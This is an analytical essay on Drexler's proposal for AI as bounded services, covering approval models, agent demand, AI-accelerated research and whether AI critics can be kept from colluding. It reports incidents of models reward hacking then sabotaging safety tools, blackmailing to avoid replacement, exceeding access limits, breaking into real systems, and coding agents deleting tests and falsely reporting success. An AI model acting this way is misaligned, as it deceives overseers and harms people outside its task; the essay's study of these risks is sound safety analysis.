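Drexler would steer services mainly with a model that predicts whether people would approve of an action or event. He suggests training it on sources such as news, history, fiction, court records, advice columns, sitcoms and moral philosophy. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Volunteers could then try to fool the model with difficult cases, and developers would train it on its mistakes.

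A model that predicts what people would approve of may not be able to predict what will happen. For example, it may correctly predict that people would be horrified if a bridge collapsed, but not whether the bridge will collapse. Such a model can help to reject a plan whose intended effects are monstrous, but it won't prevent accidents that nobody foresaw.

Drexler expects models to predict more reliably whether people will be concerned about something than whether they will approve of it. If people would probably care but the model can't predict with confidence whether they would approve, the system should ask someone. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a service that manages an apartment building.

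| Proposed action | Chance that people care | Chance that they approve | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim the lights in an empty corridor | 2% | 97% | Go ahead |
| Cut down a tree that shades the solar panels | 90% | 55% | Ask a person |
| Read tenants' letters to predict heating needs | 95% | 1% | Reject |

The same predictions could help a system avoid side effects, because they indicate which ones people consider important. Developers could also test an approval model separately from the systems it guides. If the model were part of an agent with its own goals, the agent might have an incentive to deceive them during the test.

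Searching through many plans for ones that an approval model accepts can expose the model's errors. Suppose a design service generates a million plans, of which 100 are good, and the approval model accepts all the good plans and one in 10,000 of the bad ones. It will then accept about 100 bad plans, so about half of the accepted plans are bad even though the model is almost always right. Training on difficult cases would reduce the error rate, but a more powerful search would find more of the errors that remain.

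People also differ in what they approve of, and some disapprove of what others want. Drexler thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

Part of this proposal is now common practice. Developers train language models on human judgements of their answers, using methods based on work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which Drexler cites. But they mostly use predicted approval to train the model that acts, whereas Drexler wanted a separate, stable model that could also check other systems' actions.

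### Drexler's concessions

In chapter 12, Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents", and describes AGI as a possible branch from the path of automated research. Services that can build anything could also build a dangerous agent, so they would make one easier to develop. Because many people want to build AGI, he expects that someone will do so unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that superintelligent-level services would by then be available to help control it.

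Chapter 14 adds that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. There is no sharp boundary between an agent that maximises utility and a system with reactions shaped by blind evolution, so a designer cannot rule out agency just by leaving out a utility function. Drexler calls for research on how to design stable, reliable and transparent systems, and for research that uses theories of agents to find out which systems might start to behave like agents.

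Drexler expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, and thinks that experience with them would prepare researchers for worse ones. This is plausible if the early failures are small and visible. Researchers would learn much less from failures that appear only once the services are very capable, or that the services conceal.

Drexler also accepts others' arguments that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, a form that many AI systems would tend towards, by design or by accident. He disputes only how many systems would do so. In his most worrying example, someone could deliberately give a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) access to the internet and the objective of maximising the money in certain accounts. The system might bet that a company's shares will fall and then crash a power grid.

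### Goals that come from training

Drexler argues in chapter 18 that a reward in reinforcement learning is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust a system, and that the trained system need not value it, though many people describe such a system as an agent that wants reward. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, its researchers had to keep adjusting the scores so that each game provided a useful training signal. They could not simply add up the scores as if they all measured one kind of value.

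A system could still learn to pursue a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that one can reason about an advanced AI as if it had desires, even if it feels nothing. A system that completes long projects has to notice obstacles, get around them and keep going, so training on such projects rewards behaviour that looks like wanting. Training does not ensure that the system wants what its developers intended, since different goals may produce the same behaviour during training. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review on a computer science blog, singles out for examination the first part of this argument, that we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

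Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, agrees with the sceptics. He writes that every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution, and that this has shaped deep intuitions about intelligence. AI has a different origin, which he argues changes the defaults. The core of this view was already in the 2019 report. Organisms have to survive and act in the world on their own behalf, while for an engineered system continuous existence and goals in the world are optional.

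However, a default can change during training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers an experiment that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published in November 2025. Researchers told a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is evidence against the assumption that training on bounded tasks produces only bounded dispositions.

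Imitation is another possible source of goals. In earlier tests, Claude models that faced replacement in a fictional company sometimes resorted to blackmail. Anthropic attributes this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If this is right, the models imitated those stories rather than working out that survival would help them achieve a goal. That supports Drexler's doubts about instrumental convergence, but it also means that a system may try to preserve itself without any reason to. The stories also came from the same kind of material that Drexler wanted to use to teach AI what people approve of.

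Anthropic's alignment researchers have since described cases in which models acted on their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. The researchers chose these cases to make abstract threats concrete, so the cases do not measure how common the behaviour is.

### Off-task behaviour in practice

Drexler argued that optimisation can limit a system, so optimised components of AI development systems would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

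Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behaviour that tests this argument. During tests and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

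Reaching data and fetching pages look like ways to get a task done. If so, Claude was still pursuing the task but used methods that went beyond it, and optimisation for the task would encourage such methods unless the score penalised them. Suppose a model completes a task worth 10 points 60% of the time by permitted means and 90% of the time with a forbidden shortcut, so that the shortcut adds 3 points on average. If graders notice one shortcut in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30 points for the model to score higher on average without the shortcut.

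Drexler required the score to penalise unintended effects, so these incidents do not refute him, but they show how hard that requirement is to meet. A time limit does not help much either, because a harmful action can be very short. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank.

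More serious incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later called the actions misaligned, but found that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. When researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

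This roughly fits Drexler's argument about aims, since the models kept to their exercises and did not seek power for its own sake. It is much less encouraging about safety, because a system that sticks to its task can still break into someone else's computer to finish it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), one of Anthropic's investigations of its own models, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software for users. About 2% of sessions contained severe cases of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. Such claims are particularly damaging in a system of services, where one service may have only another's report as evidence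 that a check took place.

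## Would developers build unified agents anyway?

People presumably put up with coding agents that sometimes misreport their work because handing over a whole job is convenient. If users value that convenience enough, developers may build unified agents even where a system of services would be safer. Drexler thought developers would have little practical reason to do so. Several early readers of his 2019 report disagreed, and there is now some evidence on who was right.

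### What Drexler forecast

Chapter 12 is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Drexler uses "AGI agent" to mean a single self-modifying system that has general abilities and pursues goals in the world. He disputes two reasons people had given for thinking such agents almost inevitable. The first was that any AI able to improve itself would become one, and he replies that automated research can improve AI without any system improving itself. The second was that agents would be uniquely valuable, and he replies that a collection of services that can develop further services would already do anything people might want an agent for.

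Drexler expected people to try, encouraged by scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions. But he thought stronger pressures, such as military and economic competition, would favour whatever provides good services reliably and cheaply. Those services would include ordinary agents with limited tasks. He said in his 2018 talk at EA Global that agents "are not central, they are products".

By definition, comprehensive services cover everything an AGI could do, so an agent cannot offer a service they lack. Developers might still build agents, though, because an agent might do the same work faster, better or more cheaply.

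Drexler also writes in chapter 29 that broad services at a superintelligent level "will (or readily could)" come before agents at that level. The parenthesis leaves open whether he is forecasting this order or only claiming that developers could design for it. In chapter 32 he adds that people could use the earlier services to build defences strong enough to contain the later agents.

### Better results from agents

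In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that predates the 2019 report, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tool AIs, which only supply information for people to act on. Customers ultimately want results. For example, someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination and would be happier not to drive at all.

Branwen also argues that being able to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained.

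A short proof supports this argument. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so every tool is in effect an agent that never uses its other options. Since the set of agents includes every tool, the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. Branwen notes that an agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help. The proof also concerns the best possible agent, while developers can only sell the best one they manage to train, and Branwen concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

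Drexler could accept most of the examples. A network that decides which part of an image to examine takes an action in Branwen's sense, but it has no goals in the world outside the image. AlphaGo's training produced a system that only plays Go. The examples show that systems do better when they can make choices, but they don't show that one system should make all of them.

The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic to Drexler but had trouble with the same point. In an August 2019 book review on Slate Star Codex, he asked whether intelligence could be separated from agency indefinitely, since people constantly decide what to read, whom to ask and which part of a problem to tackle first. He also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. Developers who wanted a system with common sense might let it learn by surviving in a simulated world, much as evolution produced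 people, and the system might acquire drives as well. Alexander expected pressure to build agents eventually because they would be more effective. He added that Drexler disagreed, "but I don't understand why".

The argument about value also depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose an agent saves its operator $50 a job compared with a set of supervised services, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each job of causing $80,000 of damage. The expected damage is $80 a job, so the agent is a bad bargain overall. But if the operator pays for only a quarter of the damage, its expected cost is $20 a job, and it still gains $30. So even if Drexler is right that risky agents are poor value for the world, he may be wrong about what companies will do.

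### One general system or many specialised ones

In the version of his critique on his blog Thinking Complete, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo put his main objection as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo expected unified systems to compete well partly because people use most of the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. Legal and medical work both require understanding language, weighing evidence and noticing contradictions, so it may be cheaper to train one system with those abilities than to train two. If that system could also learn new tasks as quickly as a person does, nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo thought it would then be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about, and no longer a service.

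Shah reached a similar conclusion from the history of deep learning. In end-to-end training, one network learns to turn the original input into the final output, and nobody specifies the steps in between. By 2019 this method had outperformed more structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and Shah expected the same in robotics.

Speech translation shows how dividing the work can lose information. A transcription service might turn speech into text and pass it to a translation service. If a speaker says "you're coming" with a rising tone and the transcript leaves out the question mark, the transcript doesn't show the translation service that it was a question. A network trained to translate directly from sound can use the tone.

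Drexler answered in emails, parts of which Shah published. He argued that success with end-to-end training on one task is weak evidence about a wide range of tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs. Organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning have few direct links, so modules for them need not exchange much. Where modules do work together often, they could exchange embeddings instead of text, and developers could train them jointly. In the example above, the transcription service could pass on an embedding, a list of numbers that records the speaker's tone as well as the words.

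This would probably fix the translation, but Shah pointed out that integrating the services more closely makes it harder for people to work out what information each one has or to notice when one misbehaves. Drexler's case for safety relies on people being able to do both.

About two years later, Shah restated his view in terms of data, computing power and model size. Structured systems do better until these are plentiful enough for a single network to outperform them, and harder tasks require more of each. As all three grow, single networks take over tasks that used to need several parts, while people combine the new networks to attempt something harder. Structured systems might therefore always do the most difficult work of the moment, though single networks would soon take over each particular task.

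Ngo and Shah both expected services to come first, but doubted that services would remain competitive once developers could build something more unified. As an example of an early service, Ngo suggested that AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as people do. Shah also thought that an opaque, integrated system might still be specialised for a bounded task, and so have no particular reason to search for long-term plans. In that case, Drexler's argument about goals could hold even if his argument about modules failed.

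### Leaving decisions to AI

People are slow, and they account for more of the total delay as the rest of a system speeds up. Branwen uses Amdahl's law to make this point. It is a rule from computer engineering for calculating how much faster a whole process gets when one part of it speeds up. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed.

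The same reasoning applies to removing the overseer. If people take up a fraction *h* of the time, removing them speeds the process up by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Suppose a company spends 99 days preparing a strategy and its board spends one day choosing. Then *h* is 1%, and removing the board speeds the process up by only about 1%. If AI cuts the preparation to one day, *h* rises to 50%, and removing the board doubles the speed.

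Drexler deals with this in chapter 27 by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He accepts that AI will control defensive missiles and fast trading, where a slow answer is often useless. He thinks strategic decisions involve higher stakes, less urgency and less agreement about what counts as a good result. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its judgement without giving up the choice. They can also decide in advance how to respond to an emergency. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for a very rapid counterstrike. If something unforeseen happened, a leader could still make a quick "gut choice" from a list of options.

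This argument is convincing for most strategic decisions, because few companies would gain much by choosing a strategy one day sooner. The law also sometimes requires human oversight, however long it takes. Drexler's example is biomedical research, where he counts oversight as part of the task.

The gut choice is less reassuring, because a person who can no longer judge the options adds little by picking one. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. According to Branwen, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

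Unlike in chess, though, people can disagree about the objective of a country or a company. Ngo thought companies would be tempted to settle that question too crudely. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another AI system carries it out, shareholders have no reason to keep the chief executive. They might then combine the two systems and give the result an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. That is hard to reconcile with chapter 27, where Drexler confidently expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone forces them out.

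### Drexler's second look

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after the 2019 report came out. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he acknowledged that technologies based on language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought his abstract model of how people develop and organise AI fitted quite well.

In 2019 he argued that to build an AGI agent, developers would have to fit a whole economy's worth of abilities into one system, for no obvious reward. His most important concession was that language models undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively, by showing how a single system could have very broad abilities. General systems that act as agents might also be more directly accessible than he had thought.

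Drexler now thought people would probably build such agents, although he believed services had reduced their value. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer, and attributed the continuing interest in them to inertia, convenient anthropomorphism and bragging rights. These motives still affect what people build, even if they are bad ones. Ngo had included one of them in his forecast, writing that researchers think in terms of individuals with goals and would therefore be biased towards agents.

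Drexler also predicted that the most versatile services would learn to interpret what people want and to coordinate other models, until they worked much like aligned general agents, though developers would build and supervise them differently. This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because users may be unable to tell whether such a service is a single agent or a well-organised collection of parts.

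Branwen's argument about intelligence also needs adjusting, because language models acquired wide knowledge and many skills by predicting text, with little or no practice at acting in the world. Drexler found this somewhat reassuring, because he thought training for a particular task was less hazardous than acquiring general abilities through extensive trial and error. But he called the effect of language models on his argument about rational agents "far from reassuring". A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a dangerous agent, whether or not it has any reason to.

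### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2023 Drexler wrote that strongly recursive improvement in basic AI research had not yet occurred. Three years later there was evidence that it had at least begun. Staff of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

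The main measurement is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

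METR's staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, a simple reading is that other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI accounts for the rest. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

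This is fairly close to Drexler's description, in which people and AI tools together develop the next generation of models and progress speeds up well before the process is fully automatic. Anthropic may have paid too little attention to that middle stage. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised one of the company's risk reports for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's next such analysis. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

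Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck and coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects. If code output far more than doubles, some of the extra code is probably going into work that was not worth doing when code took longer to write.

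Drexler's forecast of recursive improvement through ordinary research and development has held up best. Progress accelerated without a lone system having to rewrite itself. He did not foresee that the development tools would be general models of the same kind as the products. A company can sell a better model and also use it as a research assistant, which weakens the separation between development systems and products that some of his safety argument relied on.

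### General models in particular jobs

Alexander illustrated Drexler's view in 2019 by saying that nobody could ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. People now make both kinds of request to the same language model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained on hundreds of domains at once and improved in every one, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about shared abilities.

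If Drexler's forecast was that separately trained specialists would provide most AI services, it was wrong, as he conceded in 2023. He drew from this the more useful principle that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can adapt one general model to many jobs, and can assign roles to several models, as in Drexler's later open agency model.

The division into tasks has therefore survived better than the division into components, which reduces safety somewhat. A model trained only on translation can do little else. A general model told to translate still has its other abilities, and a clever user or a strange input may bring them out. Limiting its access to tools and information can help, but the model itself is still general.

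### The demand for agents

METR also measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, calculates that the horizon doubled about every three and a half months among models released in 2024 and 2025, or roughly tenfold a year. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

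These figures come from coding tasks and may not apply to other work. But the post also says that AI companies focus disproportionately on coding, which is itself evidence about demand. Companies are putting great effort into systems that can finish a long job without help. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies are trying to make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. They add that developers may get agents even without trying, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

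Branwen was right that customers would pay for AI that acts, but Drexler can reply that he never denied it. A coding agent that receives an assignment, works within a budget and stops when finished fits his definition of an AI service. The agents he thought worthless were self-modifying systems with general abilities and goals of their own, and the demand for coding agents doesn't show that anyone wants such systems.

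That reply is correct but becomes less reassuring as tasks get longer. Suppose a system can handle tasks that take a person 10 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 200 times as long. If the length of task the system can handle keeps growing tenfold a year, it will reach a working year in about 2.3 years. The trend may not continue, and it may not apply to running a business. But someone who can buy a year of unsupervised work will probably want the system to set its own intermediate goals, acquire what it needs and deal with opposition. Its task would still be nominally bounded, but it would have much more scope to behave like the agent Drexler hoped nobody would need.

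Drexler's forecast of low demand was therefore wrong about autonomy in general. It remains untested for AGI agents in his strict sense, but if he defends it by limiting it to those agents, it gives little guidance about the systems companies are trying to sell.

### Defences before dangerous agents

Drexler also addresses the possibility that people build dangerous agents anyway. Bostrom had described "superpowers" in areas such as hacking or strategic planning, which an agent has only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler points out in chapter 31 that an agent could be extraordinarily good at strategy by today's standards and still have no superpower if equally good strategic services were widely available.

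Chapter 32 describes how such a world might prepare:

1. AI systems compete to design attacks and defences. Simulations favour the attackers in quality, while the defenders get far more resources.
2. People install the defences that survive, with a wide margin of safety, before any dangerous agent exists.
3. Surveillance tracks which actors might have the physical means to do serious harm.
4. Security services step in to block threats, using the mildest measures that work.

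This is exploratory engineering again, which relies on large margins instead of precise predictions. Drexler contrasts it with the proposal that one aligned agent should take control of the world. He doubts anyone could define human values in a way most people would accept, and thinks powerful states might attack first if they saw such an agent coming. He considers physical security a more modest aim. Alexander found this part of the report attractive because services might help people notice a rogue agent, plan against it and fight it.

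In an exchange with Shah about the report, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why there would be time for these preparations. As soon as powerful services exist, someone could use them to design an agent, or could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. People would have a compelling reason to build an agent quickly if it might let its owner take over the world before the defences are ready. Drexler had argued that AGI agents would require conceptual breakthroughs, but he had mostly shown that they would not be simpler than services, and Dai wanted to know why they would take longer to build.

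Shah suggested that planning over very long periods might be one of the last abilities to arrive, because existing methods trained systems for bounded tasks. He agreed that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. The gap has since seemed smaller. A short program can turn a language model into an agent, and Drexler accepted in 2023 that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. His review that year left out chapters 26 to 37, including the one on security, as outside its focus or too broad and forward-looking to summarise.

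Nobody yet knows whether superintelligent agents will arrive before strong defences do. At lower levels of capability, however, the agents have come first. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and nobody had built anything like the security services described in chapter 32.

Monitoring everyone who might build something dangerous, and having the power to stop them, would also provoke suspicion among rival states. Drexler admits that his sketch leaves many questions unexplored. Ngo, who expected unified agents to eventually overtake services, thought it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building such agents.

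Ngo therefore wanted most technical research to stay focused on agents, even if services are much safer. He argued that it is generally easier to reduce a large risk than a small one. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes 4.5. The argument is weaker if research on services is much more tractable, as Drexler believed, or if the same research helps with both. For example, services that check one another's work could also check an agent's work if they do not cooperate with it.

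## Keeping many capable systems from colluding

Drexler's safety proposals depend heavily on AI systems checking one another. For example, AI critics look for flaws in designs, and defensive planners try to defeat simulated attacks. These checks don't help if the checkers collude with the systems they check, meaning that they cooperate to deceive or work against the people they serve. Many writers on AI safety expected superintelligent systems to collude, in which case adding more of them would only give people more opponents. Drexler answers them in chapter 20, "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", of his 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report.

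### Trustworthy answers from untrusted systems

The argument is much older than the report. In the acknowledgements, Drexler thanks Marvin Minsky for encouraging him, in a conversation around 1990, to write up a game-theoretic way of getting trustworthy answers from untrusted superintelligent systems. Drexler admits to procrastinating for over 25 years, and in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he regrets any confusion the delay may have caused. The essay reprints a revised version of the chapter.

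Drexler starts from a situation in which developers can build systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level, but any of these systems may have its own objectives and give deceptive answers to further them. He assumes only that developers can control what information each system receives, in training and in use.

Suppose a government wants new software to control its power grid and fears that an AI system might leave itself a hidden way in. It asks several systems to write the program, then has other systems search each version for hidden entrances. A critic that finds one can point to the lines of code, and human engineers can check those lines much more easily than they could have found them. The government needs only one critic that can find the flaw and will report it, so it does not have to trust the author or any particular critic. In Drexler's phrase, trustworthiness can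 be an emergent property, meaning that the arrangement can be trustworthy even if none of its parts are.

If this works for software, it should also work for questions about AI safety. People could then use superintelligent systems to help work out how to align superintelligent systems, which would otherwise be circular.

### Conditions for collusion

Drexler first listed five conditions that help collusion, each paired with one that disrupts it. When he revised the chapter for an online forum in 2022, he added a sixth pair, on communication. The table shows the 2022 version, along with a design that creates each disruptive condition.

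| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Several systems propose competing answers |
| A plot works with only some of them | A plot fails unless all take part | Any one of several critics can expose a deception |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have different tasks |
| Free communication | Few channels | Each component connects only to those it needs |
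| Repeated choices that all can see | Single choices, mostly hidden | Fixed models keep no memory between tasks |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge | Each system gets only the information its task requires |

Repeated interaction lets systems reward cooperation and punish betrayal, as long as they can see what the others did. Collusion also requires shared knowledge, because a system inclined to join a plot has to know that others would join too and that they expect it to.

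Drexler argues that developers have good reasons to adopt these designs even if they never think about collusion. Competing proposals and independent criticism produce better answers, and a model that doesn't change between tasks gives more consistent answers.

An exchange about the revised chapter shows that the conditions also depend on one another. A commenter pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler replied, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems different from one another.

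Both can be right, depending on how many systems a plot needs. If it needs every system, and each joins independently with a probability of 90%, ten systems collude 35% of the time and fifty collude 0.5% of the time. If it needs any five systems, and each joins independently with a probability of 20%, the chance of collusion rises from 3% with ten systems to 98% with fifty. Adding systems therefore improves safety only when a single honest one can spoil the plot. One honest critic can do so when several examine the same program, but one honest system can't when each controls part of a power grid.

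The 2022 revision was also more cautious about the effect of adding more actors. Drexler had written that the potential for collusion decreases as the number of actors increases, but now wrote that more actors "can" make collusion harder. He added that partial success in alignment could help, because a set of systems could make use of whatever good behaviour developers had trained into each one, even if developers could not rely completely on any of them.

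### Ten critics

Suppose ten critics examine the power-grid program, and each has a 50% chance of finding the hidden entrance. If each critic's result is independent of the others', the probability that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

Now suppose that 10% of hidden entrances are of a kind that none of the critics can detect, perhaps because they all learned programming from the same texts. The probability that all ten miss is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 10%. The shared blind spot makes failure about a hundred times as likely, although each critic alone is nearly as good as before.

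In the table below, each blind spot covers 10% of flaws, and separate blind spots are independent of one another.

| Critics | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Ten, with no blind spot | 0.1% |
| Ten that share one blind spot | 10.1% |
| Twenty that share one blind spot | 10.0% |
| Two groups of five, each group with its own blind spot | 1.6% |
| Ten, each with its own blind spot | 0.3% |

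Doubling the number of similar critics hardly reduces the chance of failure, while replacing half of them with critics from a different background makes failure about six times less likely. The calculation is the same if the critics stay silent on purpose, so ten critics with a common motive to hide 10% of flaws are no better than ten that cannot see those flaws.

More critics also raise more false alarms. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of sound programs, at least one of ten independent critics will object to about 40% of them. A government that threw out every disputed program would waste a lot of good work, and a hostile critic could block any program by objecting to it. The arrangement therefore works best when people can easily check an objection, such as a claimed flaw in code. Objections to a strategic plan, such as a warning that a rival state will react badly, are much harder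 to check.

### Shared errors

Today's leading language models come from competing companies, but they learn from much of the same internet text and have similar architectures. Researchers have begun to measure how alike the models' mistakes are.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On the larger one, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

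Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The errors that better models still make are therefore more likely to get past another good model. This does not mean that progress makes checking worse overall, because better models also make fewer errors.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It tended to overrate models from its own company even more. If a proposer and a critic shared mistakes in this way, the critic would pass bad answers as if the two had colluded, even if neither intended to deceive.

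Other measurements are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, reports the highest figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. An error here is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two people who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they shared no misconception about coins. Much of the correlation may therefore come from events that were hard for anyone to predict. Some of the answers had also probably leaked into the models' training data.

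Science questions with known answers avoid the problem of unpredictable events. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and finds that they sometimes give the same wrong answer, often with high confidence. All four models got the same six questions wrong. The sample is small, not every comparison reached statistical significance, and a few faulty questions could produce the same pattern.

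These results don't refute Drexler's design claim, because the studies tested general models built for similar markets, while Drexler proposes giving critics different histories and opposed tasks. Choosing the same wrong option in an exam also differs somewhat from overlooking the same flaw in a program. But the results are evidence that diversity isn't easy to achieve. A developer who buys critics from three companies can't assume that their errors are independent, and would have to test this by planting known flaws in programs and counting how often all the critics miss them.

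The hardest case is a group of copies of the same model. Adam Jermyn, a forum commenter, thought such copies might well collude, because each could reason that the others would decide as it did, and he knew of no way to prevent this. Drexler agreed that copies always collude in the trivial sense of giving the same answer to the same input, and that for some purposes a designer must count them as a single source of information. But he thought other restrictions would still work. Copies that cannot exchange new information cannot agree on a new plan, and copies without a common clock cannot synchronize their actions. Auditors can also rerun a copy from a saved state with many different inputs until it contradicts itself.

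Drexler has also suggested giving one language model many different prompts so that it simulates a varied set of short-lived agents. This takes few resources and probably produces different objections to a plan. But by his own rule about copies, a designer should hesitate to treat the agents' judgments as independent.

### Coordination without communication

Yudkowsky objected to the revised chapter on other grounds. If twenty systems are much smarter than people and can all do better by cooperating, he thought it hubris to imagine that people could get them to betray one another. Each system could simulate the range of minds it was likely to face and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. The systems would not need to exchange messages, so cutting the channels between them would not prevent cooperation.

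Drexler had anticipated something like this in a 2019 footnote. He described a worst case in which superintelligent systems, though almost isolated, infer that others like themselves exist and adopt a way of making decisions that leads them all to collude. He replied that systems this good at inference would also infer that systems unlike themselves exist, including some whose job is to judge and compete with them, and would correctly conclude that collusion was risky or infeasible.

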